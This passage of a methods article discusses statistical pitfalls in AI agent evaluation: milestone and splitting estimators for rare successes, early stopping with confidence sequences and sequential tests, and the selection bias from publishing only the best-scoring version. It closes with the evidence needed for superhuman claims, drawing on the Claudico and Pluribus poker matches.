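| Task (number of stages) | Whole runs, final answer only | Whole runs, every stage in order | Milestone estimate |
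|---|---|---|---|
| Double a number repeatedly (8) | 96% | 96% | 95% |
| Scripts based on the Collatz sequence (3) | 76% | 72% | 67% |
| Secret Santa puzzle (3) | 48% | 38% | 32% |
| Puzzles hidden in folders (5) | 79% | 46% | 39% |
| Quantities of freon (2) | 91% | 58% | 56% |
| Edit and rerun a script (2) | 3% | 1% | 0.1% |

*Success rates on six of the ten tasks.*

Two of the seven misses were by less than 2 points, which the noise in 100 whole runs could explain. The largest misses are much too big to be noise. On the freon task, 91 runs ended with the right answer, but only 58 of them also passed every stage in order. The milestone method accurately estimates how often runs do both, so it leaves out the other 33 successes, a bias that extra runs can't correct.

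These tasks were chosen to be highly sequential, which favours the method. Complex tasks can usually be completed in more ways. For example, an agent debugging a large program can fix the errors in many orders, so a fixed list of stages would exclude more of the successful runs.

The starting point of each stage can also cause errors. On the script-editing task, only seven of the 100 first-stage runs succeeded, and all seven solutions were poor. The 100 second-stage runs therefore started from at most seven different states and were a clustered sample. The milestone estimate was 0.1%, with an upper limit of 0.3%. Starting the second stage from a human-written solution instead raised the estimate to 4.3%. We can't tell which estimate is closer from the whole-run rate of 1%, because it is based on a single success. Even an agent with a true rate of 0.3% would succeed at least once in about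 a quarter of tests of 100 runs.

Phuong and colleagues used human-written starting points. These let a tester examine late stages that the agent never reaches, but they may be cleaner than anything the agent would produce, or written in a style that confuses it. They can also hide how much time and how many messages the earlier stages use. An agent that has used most of either by stage three is less likely to finish than one that starts there with its full allowance. Højmark and colleagues avoided this problem by carrying over the number of messages left.

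Starting each stage from a prepared point also removes any correlation between success at different stages. Suppose an agent misunderstands its instructions in 90% of runs and fails every stage in those runs, but passes every stage in the other 10%. If three stages are tested separately, each has a success rate of 10%. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate of 0.1% for the whole task, but the agent completes it in 10% of runs.

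### When every stage fails

The assumption that stages are independent matters most when the agent never succeeds. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a four-stage task called "Implement paper" from Phuong and colleagues' tests. Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unaided attempts at every stage. From these 40 failures per model, Phuong and colleagues calculated a 97.5% probability, under their Bayesian model, that each agent's chance of completing the whole task was below 1 in 2,700.

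Forty failed *whole* runs would give a 97.5% upper confidence limit of 8.8%. The stage-based limit is more than 200 times lower because it multiplies four small probabilities. If one hidden factor decided success at every stage, as in the example of the misunderstood instructions, the 40 stage failures would provide no more evidence than 40 failed whole runs. The failures alone can't show whether such a factor exists.

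The limit also covers only one run, while an agent in use may get many attempts. Suppose the agent in the earlier example, with three stages that each have a 10% chance of success, can make 30 stage attempts in total. It has about a 2.5% chance of finishing if each failure sends it back to the start, and a 59% chance if it keeps its progress.

For "Implement paper", Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated that if failing a stage erases all progress, the 40 failures support a claim, at 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task in 185 stage attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same evidence supports that claim for only 10 attempts. Both results assume that the agent's chance of passing a stage in real use is no higher than its chance from the prepared starting point, whatever has happened before. The test does not check this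 assumption.

### Turning human help into a probability

Phuong and colleagues proposed a second method, expert best-of-N, for stages that the agent cannot pass alone. At each step, the agent produces N possible next actions, and the tester sorts them from most to least probable according to the model. A human expert then chooses the first one that seems to make progress. If the expert chooses action number i, the method multiplies the estimated probability of success by

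1 / (i(i + 1))

This is 1/2 for the first action, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. Researchers can also express the help in bits, as log₂(i(i + 1)), so choosing the first action counts as one bit of help and choosing the third counts as 3.6.

The weight here depends only on the chosen action's position in the list, whereas in importance sampling it would depend on how likely the agent was to take that action by itself. Because the weight is never more than 1/2, an agent that needs no help for ten steps still gets an estimated success rate of 1 in 1,024.

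Højmark and colleagues tried the method on the same ten tasks, with three expert-guided runs per task and 16 possible actions at each step. The estimates were too low on every task and had little relation to the true success rates. The agent doubled a number successfully in 96% of whole runs, but the estimate was 0.4%, which is what eight first choices would give, since (1/2)⁸ is 0.4%. On the freon task, the agent succeeded in 91% of whole runs, but the estimate was 0.2%. The estimates were too low even though the researchers left failed expert-guided runs out of the average, which should have raised them.

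No conversion table can fix this, because, as Højmark and colleagues point out, adding a trivial last step, such as printing "hello world", requires at least one more bit but hardly changes the agent's chance of success. With enough trivial steps, an easy task would need as many bits as a hard one. The number of bits may still roughly indicate whether a new model needs less help than an old one on the same task, if the same expert guides both.

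In *Gemma 2* (2024), Google used both measures to evaluate its open Gemma 2 models on Phuong and colleagues' tasks. Evaluators also use milestones to give partial credit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. Evaluators measure how far each of five whole runs gets. This avoids artificial starting points, but it estimates progress rather than the probability of completing the attack. An agent that always gets stuck at the last milestone would have a high progress score and no successes.

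### Copying promising runs

Splitting methods also devote more effort to runs that are close to success, but they can do this without a fixed route. Højmark and colleagues suggested weighted ensemble sampling, which researchers first developed to simulate how proteins bind. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, adapted it to generated text. The method works as follows:

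1. Start N runs, each with a weight of 1/N.
2. Continue them all to a checkpoint and group them by some measure of progress.
3. Draw a new set of runs from each group, usually the same number for every group. Choose runs in proportion to their weights, so that some are copied and others dropped, and divide the group's total weight equally among the new runs.
4. Repeat at later checkpoints, then add up the weights of the runs that succeed.

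Suppose 10 of 100 runs look promising at the first checkpoint. The tester replaces them with 50 copies, each weighted 0.002, and reduces the other 90 to 50, each weighted 0.018. If five of the promising copies succeed and none of the other runs do, the estimated success rate is 5 × 0.002, or 1%.

The estimate is unbiased even if the measure of progress is poor. Consider a run of weight w in a group of total weight W, from which the tester draws n new runs. The expected number of copies of that run is nw/W, and each copy has a weight of W/n, so their expected total weight is still w. Runs that take an unexpected route may get fewer copies, but any success among them still counts at its full weight. In the milestone method, a run that skips a milestone would count as a failure.

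However, a poor measure of progress can make the estimate much noisier than plain sampling. Liu and colleagues estimated how often a small story-writing model would produce a toxic ending to a harmless opening. The reference probability was 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, and each estimate used 14,336 samples. The best setting in their main comparison grouped stories by the model's internal activity early on and by a toxicity score later, and it was 2.2 times as efficient as plain sampling. Using the toxicity score throughout was 0.38 times as efficient as plain sampling, and grouping stories at random was 0.18 times as efficient.

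Even with the best setting, the standard deviation across 40 repeats was 2.0 × 10⁻⁵, larger than the probability being estimated. But only 2.9% of its estimates were zero, while plain sampling with the same budget would give zero about 84% of the time. The reference probability is also uncertain, because it comes from about a million plain samples, which implies that the event happened only about 13 times.

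The method gave mixed results when estimating how often Llama-3.1-8B gives harmful responses, with 1,024 samples per estimate and five repeats. For a request about illegal goods, with a reference rate of 0.25%, the standard deviation of the estimates was 0.07 percentage points, compared with about 0.16 expected from plain sampling. For a disinformation request with a reference rate of 2.6%, it was 0.52 points, no better than the 0.50 expected from plain sampling. Five repeats give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but splitting should help most when the event is rarest.

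Because every sample comes from the original model, testers can also reuse the samples if they change the definition of the event. Liu and colleagues gradually broadened their definition of a toxic story. Under the broadest definition, two methods that had steered the model towards the original event gave estimates about 60% too low. Estimates from the best weighted ensemble settings were within 2% of the reference value.

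Multilevel splitting is a related method that starts new runs from earlier runs that reached a given level of progress, then multiplies together the shares that reach each level. Højmark and colleagues did much the same by starting later stages from the agent's own successes. This helps explain why their estimates were accurate when every success had to pass the milestones in order. Some versions choose the levels during the test. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies one such version to a model's internal activity, which gave fewer estimates of zero. *SCARCE* (2026) warns that if the same samples are used to set the levels and to estimate the probabilities of reaching them, the running estimate depends on the path the sampling takes. Setting the levels in advance avoids this.

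Liu and colleagues tested text generated from fixed prompts, and the method would be harder to apply to long agent tasks. To copy a partial run, the tester must save and restore the conversation and the whole environment, including files, running programs and accounts. This is possible in a virtual machine but not on a live website. The copies must also run independently after the split.

The tester also needs a way to judge which partial runs are promising. *Divergent Paths* (2026) estimates an agent's chance of success partway through a run by comparing it with finished runs of the same task, some successful and some not. For a task that the agent completes once in 1,000 runs, the tester may have no successful runs for comparison. The tester could then use milestones to measure progress. A run that skipped a milestone would get fewer copies, but it would still count if it succeeded.

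## Early stopping and analyst choices

Variance reduction lowers the number of runs a test needs, but testers rarely know that number in advance, so they are tempted to check the results as they arrive and stop as soon as one agent looks clearly better. With ordinary confidence intervals, this produces many false positives. Choosing a correction, a metric or a version of the agent after seeing the results also produces many false positives.

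### Why repeated checks mislead

Suppose agents A and B are equally good. If a tester checks the 95% interval for the gap between them once, at a sample size fixed in advance, the interval will exclude zero in 5% of experiments. The estimated gap fluctuates as results come in, so each extra check adds another chance of a false positive. Five equally spaced checks raise the chance of at least one false positive to 14%, ten to 19%, and 100 to about 37%. A tester who could keep collecting results and checking forever would eventually find a "significant" gap in every experiment.

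Li and colleagues simulated early stopping with poker results from language-model agents. They subtracted each agent's average result, so the true effect was zero, and drew 2,000 random sequences of 5,000 hands. They then checked an ordinary 95% interval after every hand from the 30th onwards. The interval excluded zero at some point in 1,227 sequences, a false positive rate of 61%. Half of these false positives came within 59 hands. Even with a limit of 1,000 hands, the rate was 51%.

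### Intervals that allow early stopping

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a guarantee that covers all of them together:

P(θ lies in C_n for every n) ≥ 1 − δ

Here θ is the true value, C_n is the interval after n results, and δ is the permitted error rate, such as 5%. An ordinary interval has this guarantee only at one preset sample size. With a confidence sequence, the tester can check after every result and stop for any reason.

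*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on testing explanations of how neural networks work, gives a simple construction. It allows the interval after n results an error rate of

δ_n = 6δ / (π²n²)

These error rates add up to δ over all sample sizes. For scores between 0 and 1, the half-width of the interval is √(ln(2/δ_n) / (2n)). After 1,000 independent runs, the half-width is 9.5 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for an ordinary interval at a success rate of 70%.

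Better constructions need fewer runs. Li and colleagues use an asymptotic confidence sequence, which relies on the observed variance and, like the ordinary normal interval, is only approximately valid. With their default settings, its half-width after 1,000 runs would be 4.4 points, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary interval. Matching 2.8 points would take about 2.4 times as many runs. Early stopping therefore saves the most runs when the true gap is much larger than the smallest gap the tester wants to detect.

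These guarantees assume that the expected result stays the same throughout the test. A tester should therefore run benchmark tasks in random order, because if mostly easy tasks came first, an early average would overestimate the agent's success rate.

Confidence sequences can also use results from earlier models. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses these results to decide which questions to ask next, and its interval stays valid even if the predictions based on them are wrong.

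### Sequential tests in computer chess

A tester who needs only a decision can use the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The tester names two hypotheses, such as "no gain" and "a gain of 2 Elo points". After each result, the tester divides its probability under the second hypothesis by its probability under the first and adds the natural logarithm of that ratio to a running total. With both error rates set at 5%, the tester stops and accepts the second hypothesis when the total reaches ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, and the first when it falls to −2.94.

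Repeated checking is safe here because, if the first hypothesis is true, the likelihood ratio behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. It starts at 1, its average stays at 1, and it can never be negative, so its chance of ever reaching 19 (whose logarithm is 2.94) is at most 1 in 19.

In the earlier example of 500 shared tasks, A alone solved 50 and B alone solved 30. Suppose the hypotheses are that A wins 50% or 62.5% of such disagreements. Each win for A adds ln(0.625/0.5), or 0.223, and each win for B subtracts 0.288:

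50 × 0.223 − 30 × 0.288 = 2.5

The total is below 2.94, so the tester would continue, although McNemar's test gave p = 0.033 on the same data. No other second hypothesis would have given a higher total, because A's observed share was exactly 62.5%. But if A's true share is 62.5%, the sequential test needs about 84 disagreements on average, half the 168 that a fixed-size test with the same error rates would need.

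According to Chessprogramming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, developers of nearly all top chess engines use this test. Stockfish's developers usually start with fast games, testing whether a change is worth closer to 0 or 2 Elo points, then use limits of 0.5 and 2.5 in slower games. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* explains that these limits are in "normalized" Elo, which makes the expected length of a test independent of how often the engines draw.

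Small gains still take many games to detect. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260810-1301* (2026) records a Stockfish speed improvement that passed after 480,448 games, with 124,828 wins and 123,878 losses, a lead of about 0.7 ordinary Elo points.

The hypotheses also affect how many games the test needs to detect a large gain. In a forum discussion, a developer of the engine Komodo reported a test between two versions that searched 8 and 7 half-moves ahead. With the hypotheses set at −1.5 and 4.5 Elo, the test stopped after 149 wins, 30 losses and 94 draws. Linscott replied in *sprt and margin of error* that Stockfish's settings were optimised for small improvements. A win is only slightly more likely at +4.5 Elo than at −1.5, so each win moves the test only a little closer to stopping.

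The test also gives a biased estimate of the size of a gain, because it tends to stop after a lucky streak. A tester who wants to know the size should run a fixed number of new games or report a confidence sequence.

### Early stopping with luck-adjusted scores

In August 2026, Li and colleagues combined confidence sequences with AIVAT, which subtracts luck from poker results. They used 71,439 hands that 15 configurations of language-model agents had played against GTO Wizard's program. AIVAT reduced the variance by a median factor of 54.

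They then compared how many hands it took to reach a precision of ±1 big blind per hand with and without AIVAT. With the asymptotic method, the raw results needed a median of 74 times as many hands as the AIVAT-adjusted results. With a finite-sample method, whose guarantee is exact at every sample size, the raw results needed only 1.37 times as many.

The finite-sample method saves so little because it requires a limit B on how much one hand can win or lose. Li and colleagues set this at 200 big blinds, the number of chips each player had at the start of a hand. They prove that the half-width after t hands is always at least

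4B × ln(2/α) / t

where α is 0.05 for a 95% guarantee. Reaching ±1 big blind therefore takes at least 4 × 200 × 3.69, or about 2,950 hands, even if AIVAT removes all the variance. If the adjusted results stopped near this minimum, the ratio of 1.37 means that the raw results needed only about 4,000 hands.

Some such minimum is unavoidable. Even if all t adjusted results are identical, a hand that loses 200 big blinds could still have a probability of about 3/t, by the 3/n rule for zero successes. Such hands would lower the true average by about 600/t. An exact interval must allow for that possibility, so any method that relies only on the limit of 200 needs about 600 hands to reach ±1. The rest of the minimum comes from a cap in this method's formula.

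The limit of 200 is certain only for the raw results, because a player can't lose more chips than they have. AIVAT adds corrections that could push an adjusted result past 200, although the largest adjusted result in these data was 154. Without a proof that adjusted results can never exceed the limit, the finite-sample method has no exact guarantee for them, and the ratio of 1.37 is only descriptive.

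Li and colleagues proved that the AIVAT-adjusted result of a hand of Leduc hold'em, a small research game, can't exceed 117 chips. The limit for the raw result is 13. This wider range can outweigh the benefit of lower variance. At a target of ±0.5 chips, their rule of thumb implies that the exact method would need almost four times as many hands with AIVAT as without it.

The paper's title includes "74× Cheaper" and "Certified", but neither method achieved both in no-limit hold'em. The 74-fold saving depends on an approximate method whose false positive rate averaged 12.4% instead of 5% when Li and colleagues resampled the adjusted results and monitored them continuously.

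The precision of ±1 big blind per hand is also very coarse, since it equals 1,000 mbb/hand and a player who folds every hand loses 750. In GTO Wizard's own benchmark, GPT-5.3 lost about 160 mbb/hand to GTO Wizard AI, so an interval this wide could not distinguish it from an agent that always folds. The adjusted results typically reached this precision within 57 hands. Samples that small often miss the rare hands with very large results, so they underestimate the variance, which probably contributes to the false positives.

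The asymptotic method is still useful for detecting large leads quickly. In simulations with a true lead of 200 mbb/hand, it detected the lead in every sequence, after a median of 173 hands. With a lead of 100 mbb/hand, it did so in 81% of sequences within 5,000 hands. A tester can reduce false positives by first tuning the method on separate simulated data. In Leduc hold'em, settings chosen this way gave error rates of 1.3% to 2% on new simulations.

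### Corrections chosen after the results

AIVAT is unbiased for any value function that the tester fixes in advance. In May 2026, Kim and Sandholm showed what can happen if an analyst chooses the function afterwards. They took 10,000 published hands that the poker program Pluribus had played against professionals and fitted a separate value to every situation used in the adjustment.

Fitting these values to minimise the variance made all 14 players appear to win by more than 2,000 mbb/hand, with standard errors between 25 and 113. This is impossible, because one player's winnings are another's losses. Kim and Sandholm then fitted the values to each player's test statistic, and could make every player appear either to win or to lose, with p-values below 10⁻⁶³. They stress that the original analysis of Pluribus did not do this.

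For example, suppose any of 44 cards could come next, and the analyst already knows it was the 4 of hearts. The analyst gives that card a value of 0 and each of the other 43 a value of 10. The average value before the card is 9.8 and the value after it is 0, so the correction adds 9.8 to the player's result. Swapping the two values would subtract 9.8 instead. Most exact situations occur only once in 10,000 hands, so the analyst can repeat this in hand after hand.

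The earlier proof that corrections average zero requires a value function fixed before the card or action is drawn, so it fails when the function depends on what was drawn, as in this example. The value function for hand t can therefore use everything learned from hands 1 to t − 1, but nothing from hand t or later. The same restriction applies to the decision whether to make a correction at all.

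Learning from earlier hands can make the method much more efficient. In two simulations of Leduc hold'em, Li and colleagues started with a poor model of the opponent and updated it using only past hands. This gave 77% to 79% of the variance reduction they would have gained by replacing the poor model with a perfect one.

The same rule applies outside poker, for example when a tester chooses an automatic grader and its prompt for use as a control variate.

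### Picking the best version

Developers often try several scaffolds, prompts or training checkpoints and publish the highest score. Suppose ten versions of an agent all have a true success rate of 70%, and each runs once on 100 tasks. Each score has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. If the scores were independent, the highest would average about 77%.

Versions of one agent usually succeed on many of the same tasks, so their scores vary together and the highest score exceeds the others by less. With a correlation of 0.64 between versions, the highest score would average about 74%. The developer can remove the bias from selecting the highest score by choosing the version on one set of tasks and scoring it on a new set.

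*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines this problem on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. The site let a few companies test several models privately and publish only the final version's score. In simulations, testing ten variants raised the highest score by about 100 points. Experiments on the site showed that a developer could gain an advantage even by submitting the same model several times.

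An outsider usually can't correct for hidden attempts, because their number and correlation are both unknown. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) instead calculates how many hidden attempts there could be, at each level of correlation, with a published lead still statistically significant. Its example uses 27 attempts, the number of Llama 4 variants Meta reportedly tested before release. Depending on the correlation, 27 related variants require the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. At a one-sided 5% level, the correction raises the required lead from 1.64 standard errors to between 2.3 and 2.8.

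The correlation must be calculated from the scores that determine the ranking, and it can differ greatly from how often the models agree on individual questions. In one family of models, the correlation was 0.90 across all questions but only 0.46 for the combined score, because that score gave a small mathematics test as much weight as a much larger knowledge test.

Small leads were a bigger problem than hidden selection on the leaderboard that Yang and Chen audited. Of 394 leads between neighbouring models, 391 were too small to be significant even before any correction for selection.

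The choice of metric can also change which method appears best. *Data Leakage and Redundancy in the LIT-PCBA Benchmark* (2025) compares methods for finding potential drugs and reports that the apparent winner depended on whether readers saw the mean or the median.

Testers can safely select the best configuration and stop early if they plan for both. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) gives each configuration a confidence sequence and stops testing when the best one's interval no longer overlaps the others. The procedure controls the error rate across all configurations together, so it accounts for choosing the best.

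### Many comparisons at once

Suppose that a developer compares a new model with its predecessor on ten benchmarks. If the models were equally good and the results independent, the chance of at least one significant difference would be

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

Three common corrections handle this differently:

- **Bonferroni** divides the 5% level by the number of tests, so each p-value must be at most 0.005.
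- **Holm** sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with 0.05/10, 0.05/9, 0.05/8 and so on, stopping at the first failure.
- **Benjamini-Hochberg** finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × i/10, and accepts the i smallest.

| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
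| 0.004 | 0.0050 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 0.006 | 0.0050 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 0.018 | 0.0050 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 0.030 | 0.0050 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 0.040 | 0.0050 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |

*An invented example. The other four p-values are above 0.05.*

Without a correction, six differences are significant. Bonferroni leaves two, Holm three and Benjamini-Hochberg four. Bonferroni and Holm limit the chance of even one false positive to 5%. Holm is never less powerful than Bonferroni, so it is the better choice. Benjamini-Hochberg provides a weaker guarantee, limiting the expected share of false positives among the announced differences to 5%. It suits a search for promising differences that the developer will test again.

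All three corrections need the true number of tests. If the developer published only the six smallest p-values, a reader using Bonferroni would divide by six and accept three differences instead of two.

Correcting for multiple tests also doesn't replace a new experiment. *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026), a study of chess openings, makes this correction but still treats several of its comparisons as exploratory, because its authors had chosen which moves to compare.

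Stockfish's developers test so many changes that some useless ones will pass by luck. According to Stockfish's *Creating my first test*, a standard change must pass in fast games and again in slower ones. If a useless change has at most a 5% chance of passing each test, its chance of passing both is at most 1 in 400. Developers may combine at most two changes that narrowly failed and retest them together, but only if both are trivial.

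### What an outsider needs to recheck a result

Li and colleagues recommend publishing enough data for another person to recalculate the interval at the moment the test stopped. Their list is for poker, but most of it applies to any agent evaluation:

- every result in its original order, with missing or invalid runs marked;
- the raw scores as well as any adjusted ones;
- the correction method, the data used to train it and proof that it was fixed before each result it adjusted;
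- the rule for stopping, the first point at which the test could stop and the point at which it did;
- the type of interval, its settings and the reason for any declared limit on the results;
- the random seeds, the version of the code and any departures from the original plan.

For a sequential test, *How to use the sprtt package?*, a guide to statistical software, adds both error rates, the hypothesis tested and the final likelihood ratio to the items to report. A developer who selected one version of an agent should also publish the number of versions tried and each version's score on every task. Readers could then calculate the correlation that Yang and Chen had to leave undetermined.

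A useful record can be short. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026) includes the developers' test results for a new Stockfish neural network, each with its limits and counts of game pairs. The network failed a test in fast games after 376,800 games. It passed a similar test after 22,812 games in which the engines were limited by positions searched instead of time, and it passed two tests in much slower games. The developers note that the new network runs more slowly but evaluates positions better. If they had left out the failed test, readers could not have known that the change may weaken Stockfish in fast games.

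An outsider can use published data to check the calculation, but not to find runs or versions that the developer left out. A plan with a public timestamp helps, because a reader can compare the tests listed in it with the results published later.

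## When a superhuman claim is warranted

People call an agent "superhuman" when it outperforms the people who took the same test, typical experts, the best humans, or any human. Each of these four claims needs different evidence.

| The agent is better than | Human sample | Comparison | Margin needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| the people tested | Those people, however the tester found them | Agent and people on the same tasks | The interval for the lead excludes zero after allowing for luck in runs and tasks |
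| typical experts | A random sample from a defined group, usually dozens of people | Agent against the average expert | The interval excludes zero after also allowing for differences between people |
| the best humans | Top performers, chosen by their earlier results | Agent against each of them | The agent's lead over each of them is significant after correcting for multiple comparisons |
| any human | No practical sample is enough | Agent against the best people, who have time to study it | A mathematical guarantee, or a lead far larger than the gaps between top performers |

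The tester should choose the top human performers by their earlier results. The highest human scores on the test itself are usually partly due to luck, so comparing the agent with them would understate its lead.

A short list of victories is weak evidence that an agent is better than any human. If an agent outperforms every expert in a random sample, the rule for zero successes gives a 95% upper limit on the share of experts who are better than the agent. The limit is 53% for four experts, 10% for 30 and 1% for 300, and the world's best players could easily be in that 1%.

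People can also learn an agent's weaknesses. Brown and Sandholm (2019) point out in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that AI systems beat top players at the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft 2, but people learned to beat them as they gained experience. An exact equilibrium strategy removes this risk in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, because no opponent can beat it on average, but few agent tasks offer such a guarantee.

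### The Claudico match

In 2015, the poker program Claudico played 80,000 hands of heads-up no-limit hold'em against four professionals, who finished $732,713 ahead. The lead was not quite statistically significant, so the organisers' announcement, *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015), called the match a "statistical tie".

The professionals won 92 mbb/hand, with a big blind of $100. Burch and colleagues place this result on the edge of statistical significance and note that professionals consider such a margin "huge". If the hands varied about as much as in the later Libratus match, the standard error was about 49 mbb/hand, and the 95% interval for the professionals' lead runs from −4 to +188 mbb/hand.

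This interval barely includes zero, and most of it lies above 50 mbb/hand, which professionals regard as a sizable margin. The observed result is nearly six times as likely if the true lead was 92 mbb/hand as if it was zero. The match gave no good reason to think the two sides were equal, though it did not prove that the professionals were better.

Calling every non-significant difference a tie also makes a tie easier to claim from a small experiment. After only 8,000 hands, the standard error would have been about 155 mbb/hand, so even a lead of 300 mbb/hand would have counted as a tie.

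### What an equivalence test needs

To show that two sides are about equal, a tester needs an equivalence test. The tester first chooses a margin Δ, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The usual procedure then tests two hypotheses:

- the true difference is −Δ or lower;
- the true difference is +Δ or higher.

If the data reject both at the 5% level, the tester can conclude that the difference lies between −Δ and +Δ. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside that range. (The interval is 90%, not 95%, because each of the two tests is one-sided.)

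With a margin of 50 mbb/hand, Claudico would have needed a 90% interval between −50 and +50. The actual interval runs from about +11 to +172.

If the two sides really were equal, the number of hands needed for an 80% chance of passing would be

n = ((1.645 + 1.28) × sd / Δ)²

where sd is the standard deviation of one hand. With a standard deviation of 14 big blinds and a margin of 50 mbb/hand, this comes to roughly 670,000 hands, more than eight times the length of the match. With luck-adjusted results as precise as those in the DeepStack match, about 60,000 would be enough.

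### The Pluribus experiment

Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit hold'em, played 10,000 hands against 13 professionals, each of whom had won at least $1 million at poker. Five of them sat at the table with one copy of the program. Kim and Sandholm report that Pluribus lost chips overall. After the AIVAT adjustment, Brown and Sandholm found a win rate of 47.7 mbb/hand, with a standard error of 25.0 and a one-tailed p-value of 0.028.

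Brown and Sandholm also list a result for each professional, using a simpler correction that accounts only for the private cards. Weighted by hands played, these results add up to a gain of about 73 mbb/hand for the five people at the table, which implies that Pluribus lost roughly that much by this measure.

The AIVAT figure is preferable because the chip count had a standard error of 88 mbb/hand. With an error that large, Pluribus would finish behind in chips about 29% of the time even if its true win rate were 48 mbb/hand.

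A separate experiment also favoured Pluribus. Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias, two leading professionals, each played 5,000 hands against five copies of the program. To further reduce the effect of luck, another copy replayed every hand from the human's seat, and the researchers subtracted its result from the human's. The two professionals lost an average of 32.7 mbb/hand, with a standard error of 14.9 and a one-tailed p-value of 0.014. Combining the two experiments with equal weight gives a one-tailed p-value of about 0.002.

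One argument against calling Pluribus superhuman is that its first result is weak by itself. A two-sided test gives p = 0.056, and the 95% interval runs from −1 to +97 mbb/hand. The one-tailed test used for Pluribus would probably have made the professionals' lead over Claudico significant too, with a p-value of about 0.03. The two results were almost equally strong, but Claudico's was described as a "statistical tie" while Pluribus was described as superhuman.

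A few hands can also change the estimate noticeably. The professionals played 13 more hands than the planned 10,000, and including them would have raised Pluribus's win rate from 47.7 to 50.9 mbb/hand. Brown and Sandholm were right to exclude them, because the sample size had been set in advance.

The adjustment is also hard for outsiders to check. Kim and Sandholm had the published hands but not Pluribus's action probabilities, so they could correct only for the cards. They say the original results were correct, but Sandholm is an author of both papers. The gap between −73 and +48 is fairly large. If the true win rate were +48, the simpler measure would give a result of −73 or worse less than one time in ten.

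On balance, the adjusted figure is the better estimate because its standard error is less than a third of the chip count's and it has no known bias. It supports the claim that Pluribus was probably profitable against this group.

A profit at a six-player table does not show that Pluribus was better than every person there, because a strong player can profit from weaker ones without being the best at the table. Five of the 13 professionals had win rates above 47.7 mbb/hand under the simpler correction, but their standard errors ranged from 86 to 284, so these results don't show that any of them was better than Pluribus either.

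### Many hands against few people

Playing thousands of hands against four professionals can give a fairly precise estimate of an agent's edge over those four. But a claim about professionals in general would rest on a sample of only four people.

Suppose that the agent's true edge varies from opponent to opponent with a standard deviation of τ, and that results vary from hand to hand with a standard deviation of σ. If m randomly chosen opponents each play n hands, the average edge has variance

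τ²/m + σ²/(m × n)

Playing more hands reduces only the second term. Let τ be 150 mbb/hand and σ be 14 big blinds, and suppose the tester can collect at most 120,000 hands in total.

| Opponents | Hands each | Standard error, chips won | Standard error, luck-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30,000 | 85 | 76 |
| 12 | 10,000 | 59 | 45 |
| 40 | 3,000 | 47 | 27 |

*Standard errors in mbb/hand. The last column assumes that the adjustment cuts the hand-to-hand variance to a tenth.*

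With four opponents, the luck adjustment hardly helps, and even playing unlimited hands against them would leave a standard error of 75. With 40 opponents, the adjustment cuts the standard error by more than 40%. For a fixed number of hands, recruiting more people always gives a more precise estimate for the whole population, just as adding new tasks improves precision more than repeating runs when both take the same resources.

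For a given standard error, the interval must also be wider for a small group, because four people give only a rough idea of how much people differ. The multiplier for a 95% interval is 3.18 with four people and 2.02 with 40. In the example, the margin for chips won is therefore about ±270 mbb/hand with four people and ±95 with 40.

The Claudico results show the difference in a real match. Each professional played 20,000 hands:

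| Professional | Final result | Win rate (mbb/hand) |
|---|---|---|
| Bjorn Li | +$529,033 | +265 |
| Doug Polk | +$213,671 | +107 |
| Dong Kim | +$70,491 | +35 |
| Jason Les | −$80,482 | −40 |

Treating these win rates as four observations gives a standard error of 65 mbb/hand and a 95% interval from about −115 to +298. This interval is more than twice as wide as the one for the four players themselves. The calculation is rough because luck alone could explain most of the spread in win rates, and the mirrored deals linked the results of different players.

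Neither interval corrects for how the organisers chose the players. Spice and Watts describe all four as among the world's ten best at this form of poker. If the organisers had recruited all ten, the choice of players would involve no luck, and the claim would be about those ten. But four of the top ten are not a random sample of professionals, so results against them provide little evidence about the average professional's chances.

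### Human baselines for general agents

On most agent benchmarks, a superhuman claim compares the agent's score with a human baseline, a set of scores from people who attempted the same tasks. The baseline's quality matters as much as that of the agent's score, but benchmark papers often provide little information about it.

*HumanVQA* (2026) audits 101 benchmarks for models that interpret images. A language model found the relevant passages and an author checked them. Only 49 of the benchmarks had a human baseline, and one of those stated a time limit, so readers of the other 48 can't tell how long people had to answer each question.

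Human baselines often include too few people. Suppose that experts' true success rates on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 10 points, and that the tester measures each expert perfectly. The 95% margin of error for the average expert's success rate is still about ±12 points with five experts, and falls to about ±4 with 25. An agent that scores 8 points above the average of five experts may therefore not be better than the typical expert.

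The people in the human baseline must also match the claim. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which proposes a way to compare AI systems with people across many abilities, recommends a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. This baseline suits a claim about educated adults, but an agent could exceed it in chemistry and still know much less than a working chemist.

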